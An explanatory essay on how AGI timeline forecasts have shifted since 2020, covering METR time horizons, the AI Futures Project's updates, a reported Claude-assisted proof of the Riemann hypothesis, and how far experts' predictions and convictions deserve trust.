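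The most common reason was surprise at how fast AI improved, and repeated surprises are stronger evidence than a single one. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, two coding models beat the author's expectations, which could have been ordinary variation, but the next ones did so too, which justified a bigger change of view. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters, AI experts and he himself had all underestimated progress. The critical forum post *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane* now has a note at the top reading "It looks like I was wrong!"

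Disappointment can also be short-lived. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) noted in August 2025 that AI could not yet do the eight-hour tasks expected by then if progress had been very fast. About six months later, METR's central estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 exceeded eight hours.

The people who did not change their minds mostly accept that these demonstrations happened. They think researchers are surprised by the wrong things, such as proofs and programs that a computer can check. They would be more impressed by a machine that learned a new job as a person does. Patel made much the same objection in June 2025, when he guessed that AI would take until 2032 to learn on the job as well as people do. By November 2026 he expected AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, according to The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After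 AI’s Next Leap*.

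## How have dated forecasts moved since 2020, and what moved them?

Most people who change their minds about AGI describe the change afterwards. A few have published the same kind of forecast several times, which shows what they expected at each point. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) follows 13 such people and two groups from 2023 to April 2026. It counts AGI as the point when machines could do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people. The forecasts changed direction twice:

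- From 2023 to early 2025, most forecasters moved their dates earlier. Tamay Besiroglu was an exception.
- During 2025, many moved them later, including Kokotajlo, Lifland, Amodei, the forecaster Peter Wildeford and the users of Metaculus, a public forecasting site. Only Benjamin Todd moved his earlier.
- Between January and April 2026, everyone who published a new date moved it earlier.

FutureSearch says that a few of these people use its definition only loosely, and it rounds the forecasts to four dates. The forecasters also influence each other. Kokotajlo moved his date in February 2025 because of an argument by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic. In August he recommended Ryan Greenblatt's analysis after the two talked, though his own numbers differed somewhat. All four of these forecasters are on the chart, so the chart is better evidence of how one well-informed circle changed its mind than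 of 15 separate judgements.

### Language models and the forecasts of 2020 to 2023

The best-known forecast of 2020 was Ajeya Cotra's draft report for Open Philanthropy. She wanted to know when somebody could afford to train transformative AI, and worked it out in four steps:

1. Estimate how much computing a human brain does.
2. Estimate how much computing it would take to train a neural network to match it. She used several figures, the lowest based on what one person learns in a lifetime and the highest on the whole of evolution.
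3. Project how fast chips will get cheaper, algorithms will improve and companies will raise their spending.
4. Find the year in which the cost of training falls within somebody's budget.

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra's median forecast for transformative AI was about 2050. In 2022 she moved it to 2040 and raised the chance of transformative AI by 2036 from about 15% to 35%. Deep learning had kept improving, but part of the shift came from a change in what she was forecasting. She had lowered her bar for transformative AI because she thought AI that could automate AI research would be enough.

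Her third step contained the largest error. A comment under *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes a later review by the blogger Scott Alexander, who found that Cotra had been close on spending and the price of computing. But she had assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year, when they actually improved by about 200%. Over five years, the first rate makes the same amount of computing 3.7 times as effective, and the second 243 times. Her 30% figure came mainly from one study of a single image-recognition task.

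Forecasts on Metaculus moved further. Its users put general AI about 50 years away in 2020, but by early 2025 their median was 2031, according to a review by 80,000 Hours. Their question also requires a system that can assemble a complicated model car, so slow progress in robotics could make the forecast date later even if AI could already do all office work.

AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) gives the longest personal records. In it, Kokotajlo and Lifland traced their own median dates for AGI, which they define as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. They said their medians had shifted earlier by a year and a half, so the April 2026 row below subtracts that amount from their previous dates.

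| Forecast made | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | about 2070 | no record |
| Early 2020 | about 2050 | no record |
| November 2020 | 2030 | no record |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| Mid-2022 | 2029 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

Kokotajlo's early dates are rough because he inferred the first two from the probability he had given for a single year, and his November 2020 forecast was for a "point of no return", which could come before AGI. Even so, his forecast moved about 20 years earlier in 2020, the year OpenAI released GPT-3, and had reached 2027 by the end of 2022.

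Lifland changed his forecast more slowly because he assumed that people drawn to AI safety were biased towards early dates. In July 2022 he wrote that he and other forecasters had "badly underestimated" progress on two tests, one of competition mathematics and one of exam questions in many subjects. By January 2024 his forecast had moved another 12 years. He no longer remembers exactly why, but says GPT-4 was probably a reason.

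### Why many forecasters moved later in 2025

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) describes month by month how AI might automate coding, then AI research, and reach superintelligence by the end of 2027. It predicts that over the next decade superhuman AI will have a greater impact than the Industrial Revolution. People paid attention partly because of Kokotajlo's record. In 2021 he had published a similar scenario for the years up to 2026, which Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* calls a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of what then happened.

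Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027 to 2028 by the time the scenario came out. He had accepted Lifland and Jurkovic's argument that an AI with high test scores still has several gaps to close before it can do the real work. He also suspected that his intuitions had changed because progress from pretraining seemed to have slowed. By November 2025 he was saying "around 2030".

Lifland moved his forecast from 2031 to 2033 in July 2025. He had corrected errors in the group's forecasting model, and he also cited "downlift", the finding that AI tools could slow programmers down. METR had just published a trial in which experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI. He then moved his forecast to 2035 because of early results from a new forecasting model. Part of the shift came from better modelling and would have happened even if AI had progressed as he expected.

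AI Futures Project's median dates for AGI moved later, by about two and a half years for Kokotajlo and three and a half for Lifland. Newspapers made the change look like an admission that the scenario had failed. The Independent reported in January 2026 that the group had pushed automated coding back from 2027 to the 2030s, a comparison the group objected to. The two dates are different measures, so the gap between them doesn't show how far the forecast moved. The group had thought 2027 was the most likely year, while the later date was what its new model gave when every input was set to its median value.

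### METR's time horizons

The forecasters reversed direction in early 2026 mostly because of METR's time horizons. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mainly in software, and has AI systems attempt the same ones. It then fits a curve showing how a system's chance of success falls as tasks take people longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which a system succeeds half the time. The 80% horizon is much shorter because it requires a higher success rate.

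AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) used this trend to forecast when AI would become an "automated coder", meaning that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. Kokotajlo and Lifland had thought the time horizon doubled every 5.5 months. After METR revised its tests and added new models, Kokotajlo changed his estimate to 4 months and Lifland changed his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years of work to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He moved his date for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030.

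A simple calculation shows how much each change matters. The longest 80% horizon in April 2026 was about an hour and a half, and a working year is about 2,000 hours. If the horizon keeps doubling at a steady rate, it reaches the required length on these dates:

| 80% horizon required | Doubling every 5.5 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| Three years of work | October 2031 | April 2030 |
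| One year of work | January 2031 | October 2029 |

The faster doubling brings the date forward by more than a year, and the lower requirement by only six to nine months. Kokotajlo's own date is earlier than any of these because progress in his model speeds up as AI takes over more of the research.

Time horizons have serious weaknesses for this purpose. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, wrote that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. People also disagree strongly about whether the doublings will get faster. In that August update, the three forecasters gave most weight to another method, which extrapolates how much AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies:

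1. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made these programmers twice as fast, a gain of 1 on top of their normal speed.
2. He thought the gain doubled every five months.
3. He guessed that an automated coder would make them 20 times as fast, a gain of 19.
4. Going from 1 to 19 takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, which gives May 2028.

The first number is very uncertain. A METR study had found that AI sped programmers up by a factor of only 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff had estimated their own speed-up at about a factor of 4. Using 4 in the first step gives a forecast of September 2027, and using 1.2 gives May 2029.

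The group's third method extrapolated AI companies' revenue, and all three methods gave similar dates. Kokotajlo took the agreement as a reason for more confidence, since he had guessed the inputs without working out the results. But *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* notes in a footnote that the forecasters may have unconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed their existing views, and that Lifland had seen some results before choosing his inputs.

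| August 2026 forecast for an automated coder | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Lifland's range covers 43 years, so his moves of a year or two are small compared with his uncertainty. The three forecasters also decided that their dates would now assume AI progresses as fast as is technically possible, which they had not done consistently before. The assumption matters because OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work in 2026, and a government could force a longer pause.

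### From 2030 to 2027 in three months

METR published its study of Anthropic on 5 November 2026, and the AI Futures Project responded five days later. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. By this they mean, roughly, that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. This is harder than automating coding because the AI must also decide which experiments are worth running. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

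They took METR's estimates to mean that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast as before. Kokotajlo's model, the most aggressive of the group's August models, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. According to 凤凰网, AI doesn't have the same effect in *AI 2027* until about April 2027, so on this measure the world was five months ahead of a scenario it had trailed all year.

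The update used several methods to date the superhuman AI researcher:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| The group's full model, keeping only the simulations that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Extending recent progress in AI's judgement about research in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growth in how much each gain in capability speeds up research | July or December 2027 |
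| Extending Anthropic's records of how much of its research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extending what staff report about their own productivity | Mid-2028 |

The methods agree fairly well, but they rely heavily on data from one company, and the 1.7 figure rests partly on evidence that outsiders can't see. The earliest date comes from a model that had given present conditions a very low probability. The group kept the model and discarded the simulations that didn't match those conditions. If the model was wrong about how AI speeds up research, the remaining simulations may share the mistake. Lifland and colleagues listed possible explanations for the model's failure but could not settle on one, and said they had published quickly because the matter was urgent.

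The group also wants an industry-wide pause, and an early date helps make the case for one. But in 2025 the group had moved its dates later, which weakened that case and drew mocking headlines. This is a reason to think its forecasts are sincere.

Some people who accepted METR's findings changed their forecasts less. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He worried that people were starting to treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome when it was only a serious possibility. He also thought many of them should have changed their forecasts months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how fast they were progressing.

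At least one early date should be settled soon. Anthropic had predicted extremely powerful AI by early 2027, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* expected this prediction to be clearly disproved by the middle of that year. Redwood's own forecast for early 2027 was AI that might make research engineering at the leading companies about twice as fast. If METR is right, overall progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed by October 2026, which is a larger change because engineering is only one part of that progress. So Redwood was probably too cautious about how much AI would speed up research, even if it turns out to be right that extremely powerful AI won't arrive by early 2027.

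### Why does another panel expect 2050?

In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed superforecasters and a panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from industry. Its report, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), gives a median date for AGI of 2050 among the experts and 2047 among the superforecasters. The experts' median is 23 years later than the AI Futures Project's date for a superhuman AI researcher.

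The expert date assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, to which the median expert gave an 80% chance. On that assumption, the experts saw a 25% chance that it would come by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying by 80% gives rough overall chances of 20%, 40% and 60%. Without the assumption, the year by which they saw an even chance of AGI is therefore closer to 2057.

The panel's definition is also strict. In every mainly non-physical occupation, a system has to do at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks better than a professional at the 90th percentile. It must be on sale and cost no more than five times as much as a person doing the same work. More than half of the panel also has to agree that such a system exists. A system that was superhuman at AI research would not count if a company used it only internally and it performed badly at law or nursing administration.

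These conditions explain some of the gap, but most of it is probably a real disagreement. The AI Futures Project also forecasts AI that can automate all white-collar work, which is about as demanding as the institute's definition, and gives it a 35–65% chance before 2028. The panel's experts gave AGI only about a 20% chance by 2039. Waiting for a product to go on sale, get cheaper and convince a panel might add a few years, and so might a deliberate slowdown, but these delays are unlikely to add more than a decade.

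Part of that disagreement is about whether the recent pace will last. The Forecasting Research Institute asked the same panel about METR's 80% time horizon, which was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, but didn't expect a 50% chance of eight hours until 2030. Together, these forecasts imply that the horizon will double about every seven months in 2026, then take more than two years to double again. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. If the horizon doubled every four months from there, it would pass eight hours before the end of 2026.

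Forecasters who agree about test scores can also disagree about what they mean. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives the example of Lifland and Mechanize, a company whose founders include Besiroglu and Ege Erdil. According to Epoch AI, a crucial difference between their timelines is how far they trust test scores as a guide to progress towards machines that can do every job. A forecaster who shares Mechanize's lower trust in the scores has little reason to change a forecast when the next model does well on tests.

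The panel gave a date for AGI only once, so we can't tell which way its members' forecasts of that date were moving. But it answered another question twice, first in summer 2025, about how important AI would be by 2040. Answers used a 1-to-10 scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, which puts credit cards at 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. In 2026 the experts gave a 35% chance to level 8 and another 35% to levels 9 and 10 combined. So people who expect AGI around 2050 can still think there is about a one in three chance that AI will matter at least as much as agriculture by 2040.

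### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Ten days after the AI Futures Project's update, a much more precise forecast failed. On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous unsolved problems in mathematics.

Bernhard Riemann proposed his hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which takes a number with two parts and returns another. Riemann conjectured that, apart from a set of well-understood cases, every point where the function equals zero lies on one straight line. If so, the prime numbers are spread about as evenly as they can be. A standard formula estimates how many primes are below a given number. If the hypothesis is true, the estimate for a trillion trillion is off by no more than about 2 trillion, out of some 18 billion trillion primes. Alpöge and Claude also claimed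 a proof of the generalised hypothesis, which covers a wider family of functions. The Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating told Hindustan Times (2026) that this was "vastly more important".

They released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. A day later, two independent groups of Lean experts said they had "full confidence" in the proof. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, the experts had used several checking programs, so the proof could be wrong only if all of those programs had unnoticed bugs. People also have to confirm that the theorem written in Lean is the Riemann hypothesis, but they can do that by reading a short passage of code.

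Checking the proof is much easier than understanding it. Alpöge withheld Claude's ordinary-language explanation of more than 250,000 pages because he considered it unreadable. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who helped verify the result, said mathematicians knew the proof was correct but "just don't know what the proof is". Within a week, Anthropic had used Claude to cut the code from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, according to Zvi in *AI #196*. The shorter version should be easier to study.

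According to Alpöge's account, which Zvi quotes, Alpöge chose to combine two ideas that had worked in a simplified setting, and found the corresponding real problem. The proof builds on Sergei Stepanov's older argument for a simpler version of the hypothesis. Stepanov used functions that equal zero many times over at the same point. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent, so Alpöge and Claude used a long chain of operations called theta lifts instead. Claude proposed the chain's length, which would be a thousand links for a sum over the first million numbers. Alpöge wrote that there were tens of such surprises, and that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end.

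This account comes from an Anthropic employee, and the Lean code can't be used to check who had which idea. If it is accurate, Claude supplied much of the invention. However, a leading expert chose the approach, and his timeline starts with a result that OpenAI announced on 6 October, six weeks before the work was finished. The mathematician Alessandro Maria Masullo also has a draft proof of more than 900 pages, written without AI, but he says it is far from ready.

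Almost nobody had expected a proof so soon. The Metaculus forecast was in the 2040s in July and about 2035 just before the announcement. Five weeks before the announcement, Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had guessed "maybe 2050". Superforecasters surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute had given a 10% chance that anyone would solve another of the Millennium problems, a famous set that includes this one, by the end of the year. When asked for the chance of a proof within a 40-day window, Claude answered 0.05%.

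Some of these numbers exaggerate the error. Zvi points out that many Metaculus users rarely revise their forecasts, so the site's forecast was partly out of date. A median of 2035 also leaves some chance of 2026. But forecasters were still about nine years too late, despite months of striking results in mathematics and a question whose meaning nobody disputed. Forecasts of AGI can also go wrong because people disagree about what counts as AGI.

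The next forecasts may have overcorrected. Within days, betting markets' estimate of the chance that somebody would resolve P versus NP before 2028 rose from 5% to over 50%. P versus NP is the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answer it can quickly check. Zvi called the jump an overreaction, although he thought 5% had been too low.

### Does ability in mathematics carry over to other work?

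Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks the methods behind the proof should make AI "very good at anything you can definitely test", including improving AI. He compared the proof to a company's announcement that it had made a million tons of partly enriched uranium. The uranium can't yet be used in a weapon, but the same process could enrich it further. *Understanding AI* describes this as a serious possibility, along with another in which AI solves the hardest problems in mathematics but still struggles to plan a wedding.

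Mathematics is unusually well suited to AI because Lean can check an argument with very little computation, so a system can try an enormous number of ideas. Some AI research, such as making a program run faster, is similar. But testing a new training method at full scale takes weeks and many chips, and no test can show that a model will behave well once it is more powerful than the people checking it. The proof is therefore better evidence for a superhuman AI researcher than for AI that can do all white-collar work, though it is incomplete evidence for either.

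Mathematicians have a related doubt about whether the proof contains new concepts. Much of their work is inventing concepts that explain why something is true, and many expected the Riemann hypothesis to require new ones. When they studied OpenAI's earlier proof of a weaker version of the hypothesis, they found many familiar ideas in a new combination. Keating thought at first glance that the full proof used "completely different ingredients", while his Oxford colleague James Maynard told Hindustan Times it was too early to say how much of it was new theory. If Claude invented new concepts, people would have reason to expect more from it in fields where progress depends on finding the right concept. Combining known techniques on a scale no person could manage would still be extraordinary, but it would give people less reason to expect the same in fields with fewer techniques to combine.

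The first signs from other kinds of work are mixed. In early December, Zvi judged in *AI #197* that OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was more intelligent than its predecessors but less useful in many ways, and he still mostly used Claude. This is one person's experience, but it fits the idea that a model can get better at hard problems without getting better at ordinary ones.

The same post reports that American security agencies had issued a joint statement on recent advances in cryptography and hacking, and that eight large technology companies were urging a rapid move to new forms of encryption. Zvi seems to attribute the advances to AI, but warned that the situation wasn't yet clear. If the advances did come from AI, its mathematical ability has already begun to affect people outside mathematics. But breaking codes is largely mathematics, and a computer can check immediately whether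 a code is broken, so this wouldn't show that AI could handle a task like planning the wedding.

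## Is the researchers' conviction evidence that they are right?

Forecasters expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis much later than it came, but the most famous predictions about AI were much too early. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, wrote that machines would be able to do any work a person could within twenty years. Marvin Minsky wrote in 1967 that researchers would largely solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence within a generation. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted him as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years, although he later disputed the quotation.

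Geoffrey Hinton made a narrower mistake in 2016. He said people should stop training radiologists because it was obvious that deep learning would do better than them within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later, radiologists' employment and wages are still rising. Hinton has since said he was thinking only of reading scans and spoke too broadly. Programs did become good at reading many kinds of scan, so he was closer to being right about the technology than about the job.

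These men knew as much about AI as anyone, so expertise and conviction do not guarantee a correct prediction. But people remember bold predictions better than cautious ones. In Michie's 1972 survey, two years after the *Life* article, the median answer was 50 years.

### Forecasts that were too late

More recent forecasts of what AI would be able to do have often erred in the other direction. In 2022, 169 superforecasters and experts in various fields took part in a tournament about threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports how they did on the 38 questions, out of 172, that had been settled. This is how likely they had thought four of the results in AI:

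| What AI achieved | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

All four results came from the same advance in language models, so the forecasters' misses are closer to one large error than to four separate ones. The forecasters weren't pessimistic about technology in general, since they expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and it cost $7.50.

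Forecasts over shorter periods have done better. Epoch AI found that the median forecast for the best 2025 score on a test of extremely hard mathematics was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. The same forecasters underestimated the score on a test of hacking by 20 percentage points. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked the dates that researchers had predicted for milestones in AI Impacts' 2016 survey. Six dates were too early and six were too late, usually by only a little.

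So experts have a respectable record of predicting progress on particular tasks a few years ahead, though recently they have tended to underestimate it. It is harder to say what this implies about AGI. In the 2022 tournament, people who did well on the short-run questions were no more likely to hold any particular view about long-run risks, so a correct prediction of a test score gives us little reason to trust someone's forecast about the end of the world.

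### Armstrong and Sotala's study, and its mistake

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) examined 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level machines. Armstrong reduced each date to a single year, for instance by taking the middle of a range. They reported that 21 of 62 expert predictions (34%) and 13 of 33 non-expert ones (39%) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away. The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed followed much the same pattern.

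A date about twenty years away is convenient for a researcher because it is soon enough to make the work seem important and late enough that nobody will prove the researcher wrong for most of their career. Armstrong and Sotala also tested a less flattering theory, that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying. They rejected it because only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's life expectancy.

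Their comparison of experts with non-experts turned out to be a spreadsheet error, as Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, explained with the agreement of both men. The column they had used recorded how someone reached a prediction, such as by a model or by personal authority, and they had read it as recording who was an expert. Rodney Brooks, I. J. Good and Jürgen Schmidhuber each appeared in both groups. Armstrong then sorted the predictions again by the person's occupation:

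| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse", but the groups do seem to differ. This shows only that the experts didn't think like everyone else, not that they were more accurate. After the correction, every group except the last still tended to say about twenty years.

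The study's theoretical argument still stands too. Experts judge well when they face similar problems repeatedly and soon learn whether they were right, but no one predicting when AGI will arrive has seen it happen before. Armstrong and Sotala added that people can predict steady work much better than they can predict insights. They gave a proof of the Riemann hypothesis as an example of an insight whose date mathematicians seldom try to predict.

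AI Impacts' survey of December 2024 put high-level machine intelligence 18 years away, which still fits the old habit of saying "twenty years". That habit can't explain the AI Futures Project's forecasts for 2027, because anyone who names next year can soon be shown wrong. These forecasts could still be wrong, as the three-to-eight-year forecast in *Life* was.

### Reasons to discount what AGI researchers believe

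People who expect AGI soon are more likely to choose to work on it. Suppose 1,000 students all know the same things about AI, and 100 of them expect AGI within 20 years. If half of those 100 go into AGI research and 5% of the other 900 do, the field gains 95 researchers, 50 of whom expect AGI within 20 years. That is more than half of the new researchers, compared with 10% of the students, even though none of them has learned anything new about AI.

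According to AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts*, the median AGI researcher expected human-level AI about two decades earlier than the median researcher elsewhere in AI. Selection bias would predict a gap in this direction, but AGI researchers might also know more. AI Impacts' *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?* considers self-selection, real expertise and people's usual optimism about how long their own projects will take, and concludes that all three would produce similar data.

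Self-selection can explain why a group of researchers starts out expecting human-level AI soon, but not why an individual researcher changes their mind. Hinton and Bengio had worked in the field for decades, expecting human-level AI to be far away, before they shortened their estimates in 2023.

Another reason for doubt is that employees of AI companies often hold shares, which are worth more if investors expect AGI soon. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* accepts that company leaders are optimistic and want to raise funds. It still gives their views some weight, because they know the most about the next generation of systems and have been among the most accurate about recent progress.

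This argument is difficult to use consistently. The Contrarian's *The Other AIs* suggests that frightening predictions attract funding, and that even a slowdown might help companies increase their profits before selling shares to the public. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* observes that people take the developers' alarm as proof that the danger is serious or that the companies want to escape an expensive race. If self-interest could explain optimism, alarm and calls to slow down equally well, it can't help us tell which is sincere.

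Beliefs also spread within a small community, as when the forecasters persuaded each other in 2025 to move their predicted dates. Outsiders then hear an unrepresentative selection of the community's views, because predictions that general intelligence will arrive soon are more likely to be published, according to AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions*.

Finally, knowing how to build a system is different from knowing what it will do to an economy. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that disagreements about whether AGI would transform society are mostly about the history and future of technological change, and much less about the technology itself. If so, machine learning researchers have no special authority on the claim about reach. Hinton's mistake about radiologists is consistent with this, since hospitals need radiologists to do more than read scans.

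### "The argument to end all other arguments"

The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, made a broader criticism in *The AGI Mythology* (2025). It argues that AGI has become so abstract and supposedly so powerful that it takes priority over every other goal. Its example is Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, who said that people aren't organised to solve climate change, so it would be better to build the data centres and let AI solve it. This makes a political problem look like a technical one. People would still have to get countries to cooperate and find homes for those displaced by floods.

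AI Now argues that people who promoted earlier technologies as quick fixes at least had to explain how those technologies would work, whereas AGI's supporters can say that the machine will find the answer. The promise of AGI also keeps money flowing to the few companies that own enough data and chips. Warnings about extinction have a similar effect, because they also portray AI as all-powerful. The institute sees a precedent in the Strategic Computing Initiative of the 1980s, which it calls a failure. The American government spent about a billion dollars on that program with similar hopes.

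The institute is also concerned about who counts as an expert. Nurses understand patient care better than programmers do, but they have had to fight for a say in how hospitals use AI. The institute cites a case in which researchers claimed that an AI-driven laboratory had discovered more than forty new materials, but two materials chemists then found systematic errors in the work.

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres criticised the ideas behind AGI in "The TESCREAL Bundle" (2024). TESCREAL is an acronym for seven overlapping movements, including effective altruism, longtermism and transhumanism, the effort to use technology to go beyond human limits. Gebru and Torres argue that these movements inherited attitudes from twentieth-century eugenics, such as ranking people by intelligence and hoping to breed or build something better. In their account, this explains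 why wealthy supporters regard AGI as humanity's destiny and pay little attention to the people whom existing AI systems harm.

They also make an engineering argument that doesn't depend on this history. Engineers normally test a product against a defined list of uses. A system meant to do everything has no such list, so nobody can show that it is safe. They would rather researchers build systems with a limited purpose.

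Some evidence supports their history. A book by Ray Kurzweil, a leading transhumanist, persuaded Shane Legg, and Ben Goertzel's childhood contempt for "fundamentally defective humans" is close to what they describe. But McCarthy and his colleagues proposed to build thinking machines in 1955, long before effective altruism or longtermism existed, and Hofstadter and Chollet came to take AGI seriously by quite different routes.

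These criticisms are most convincing when they are about priorities. Even if AGI were certain to arrive in 2030, it wouldn't follow that governments should stop working on climate change until then. The criticisms are less convincing when they are about what AI can do. AI Now cites scholars who think large models can only reflect, compress or remix what people have already made. But if the proof of the Riemann hypothesis counts as remixing, models can do a great deal of difficult work by remixing.

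### What the critics leave open

An idea can have disreputable origins and still be true. Johannes Kepler searched for patterns in the planets' orbits partly because he believed God had arranged them according to musical harmonies. Astronomers kept his laws because they fitted the observations. Similarly, AGI might be near even if many people believe in it for bad reasons.

Company employees also see results before anyone else. METR's study of Anthropic was a partial check on their claims, since outsiders examined the internal data and agreed that progress had accelerated. Some people have also spoken against their own interests. Hinton left a senior job at Google to speak freely, and Jacob Coxon resigned before any of his Anthropic shares vested.

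Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* complains that journalists barely questioned how much Coxon, a junior researcher, could know. It quotes the linguist Emily Bender's objection to "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". The complaint is fair. Giving up money is good evidence of sincerity, but sincere people can be mistaken, and Coxon's years of training models gave him no special knowledge of how governments or economies would respond.

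### How much should one statement count?

The value of a statement depends on how much more likely the person would be to make it if it were true than if it were false. Suppose you think there is a 30% chance that AGI is near, meaning within ten years. An employee of an AI company then tells you that it is. Say the probability of hearing this is 0.9 if AGI is near, and 0.6 if it isn't, because the employee chose the field, owns shares and has lunch with other believers. Now imagine 100 such cases:

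1. AGI is near in 30 of them, and the employee says so in 27.
2. It isn't near in the other 70, but the employee still says that it is in 42.
3. The employee therefore says it in 69 cases and is right in 27 of them, or 39%.

The employee's statement that AGI is near should raise your estimate only from 30% to about 39%, because the employee is one and a half times as likely to say it when it is true as when it is false. A long-standing sceptic is less likely to say it in either case. But if the sceptic's probability of saying it is 0.4 when it is true and 0.1 when it is false, the sceptic is four times as likely to say it when it is true. The sceptic would then say it in 12 of the 30 true cases and 7 of the 70 false ones, so hearing it from the sceptic should raise your estimate to 12 out of 19, or about 63%.

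The same numbers show what to make of a believer who loses faith, or a sceptic who doesn't move:

| What happens | Probability if AGI is near | Probability if it isn't | 30% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The believer says AGI is near | 0.9 | 0.6 | 39% |
| The believer says it isn't | 0.1 | 0.4 | 10% |
| The sceptic now says AGI is near | 0.4 | 0.1 | 63% |
| The sceptic still says it isn't | 0.6 | 0.9 | 22% |

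The last row is easy to forget because it isn't news when a sceptic doesn't change their mind. If one sceptic changes sides and three others independently don't, the estimate is about 34%, barely above where it started. So anyone who counts Hinton's and Bengio's changes of mind as evidence also has to count the fact that LeCun, Marcus and Mitchell haven't changed theirs.

All these numbers are invented, and real ones would be hard to agree on. They apply only to the question of how near AGI is. On AGI's economic effects, an AI researcher's two probabilities should be closer together, because the researcher knows less about that subject.

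### Statements that share a source

If two sceptics changed their minds independently, the estimate would rise from 30% to 87%. If instead both saw the same demonstration, and the second was bound to react as the first did, the second reversal would be certain once the first had happened, whether or not AGI was near. It would therefore add no evidence, and the estimate would stay at 63%.

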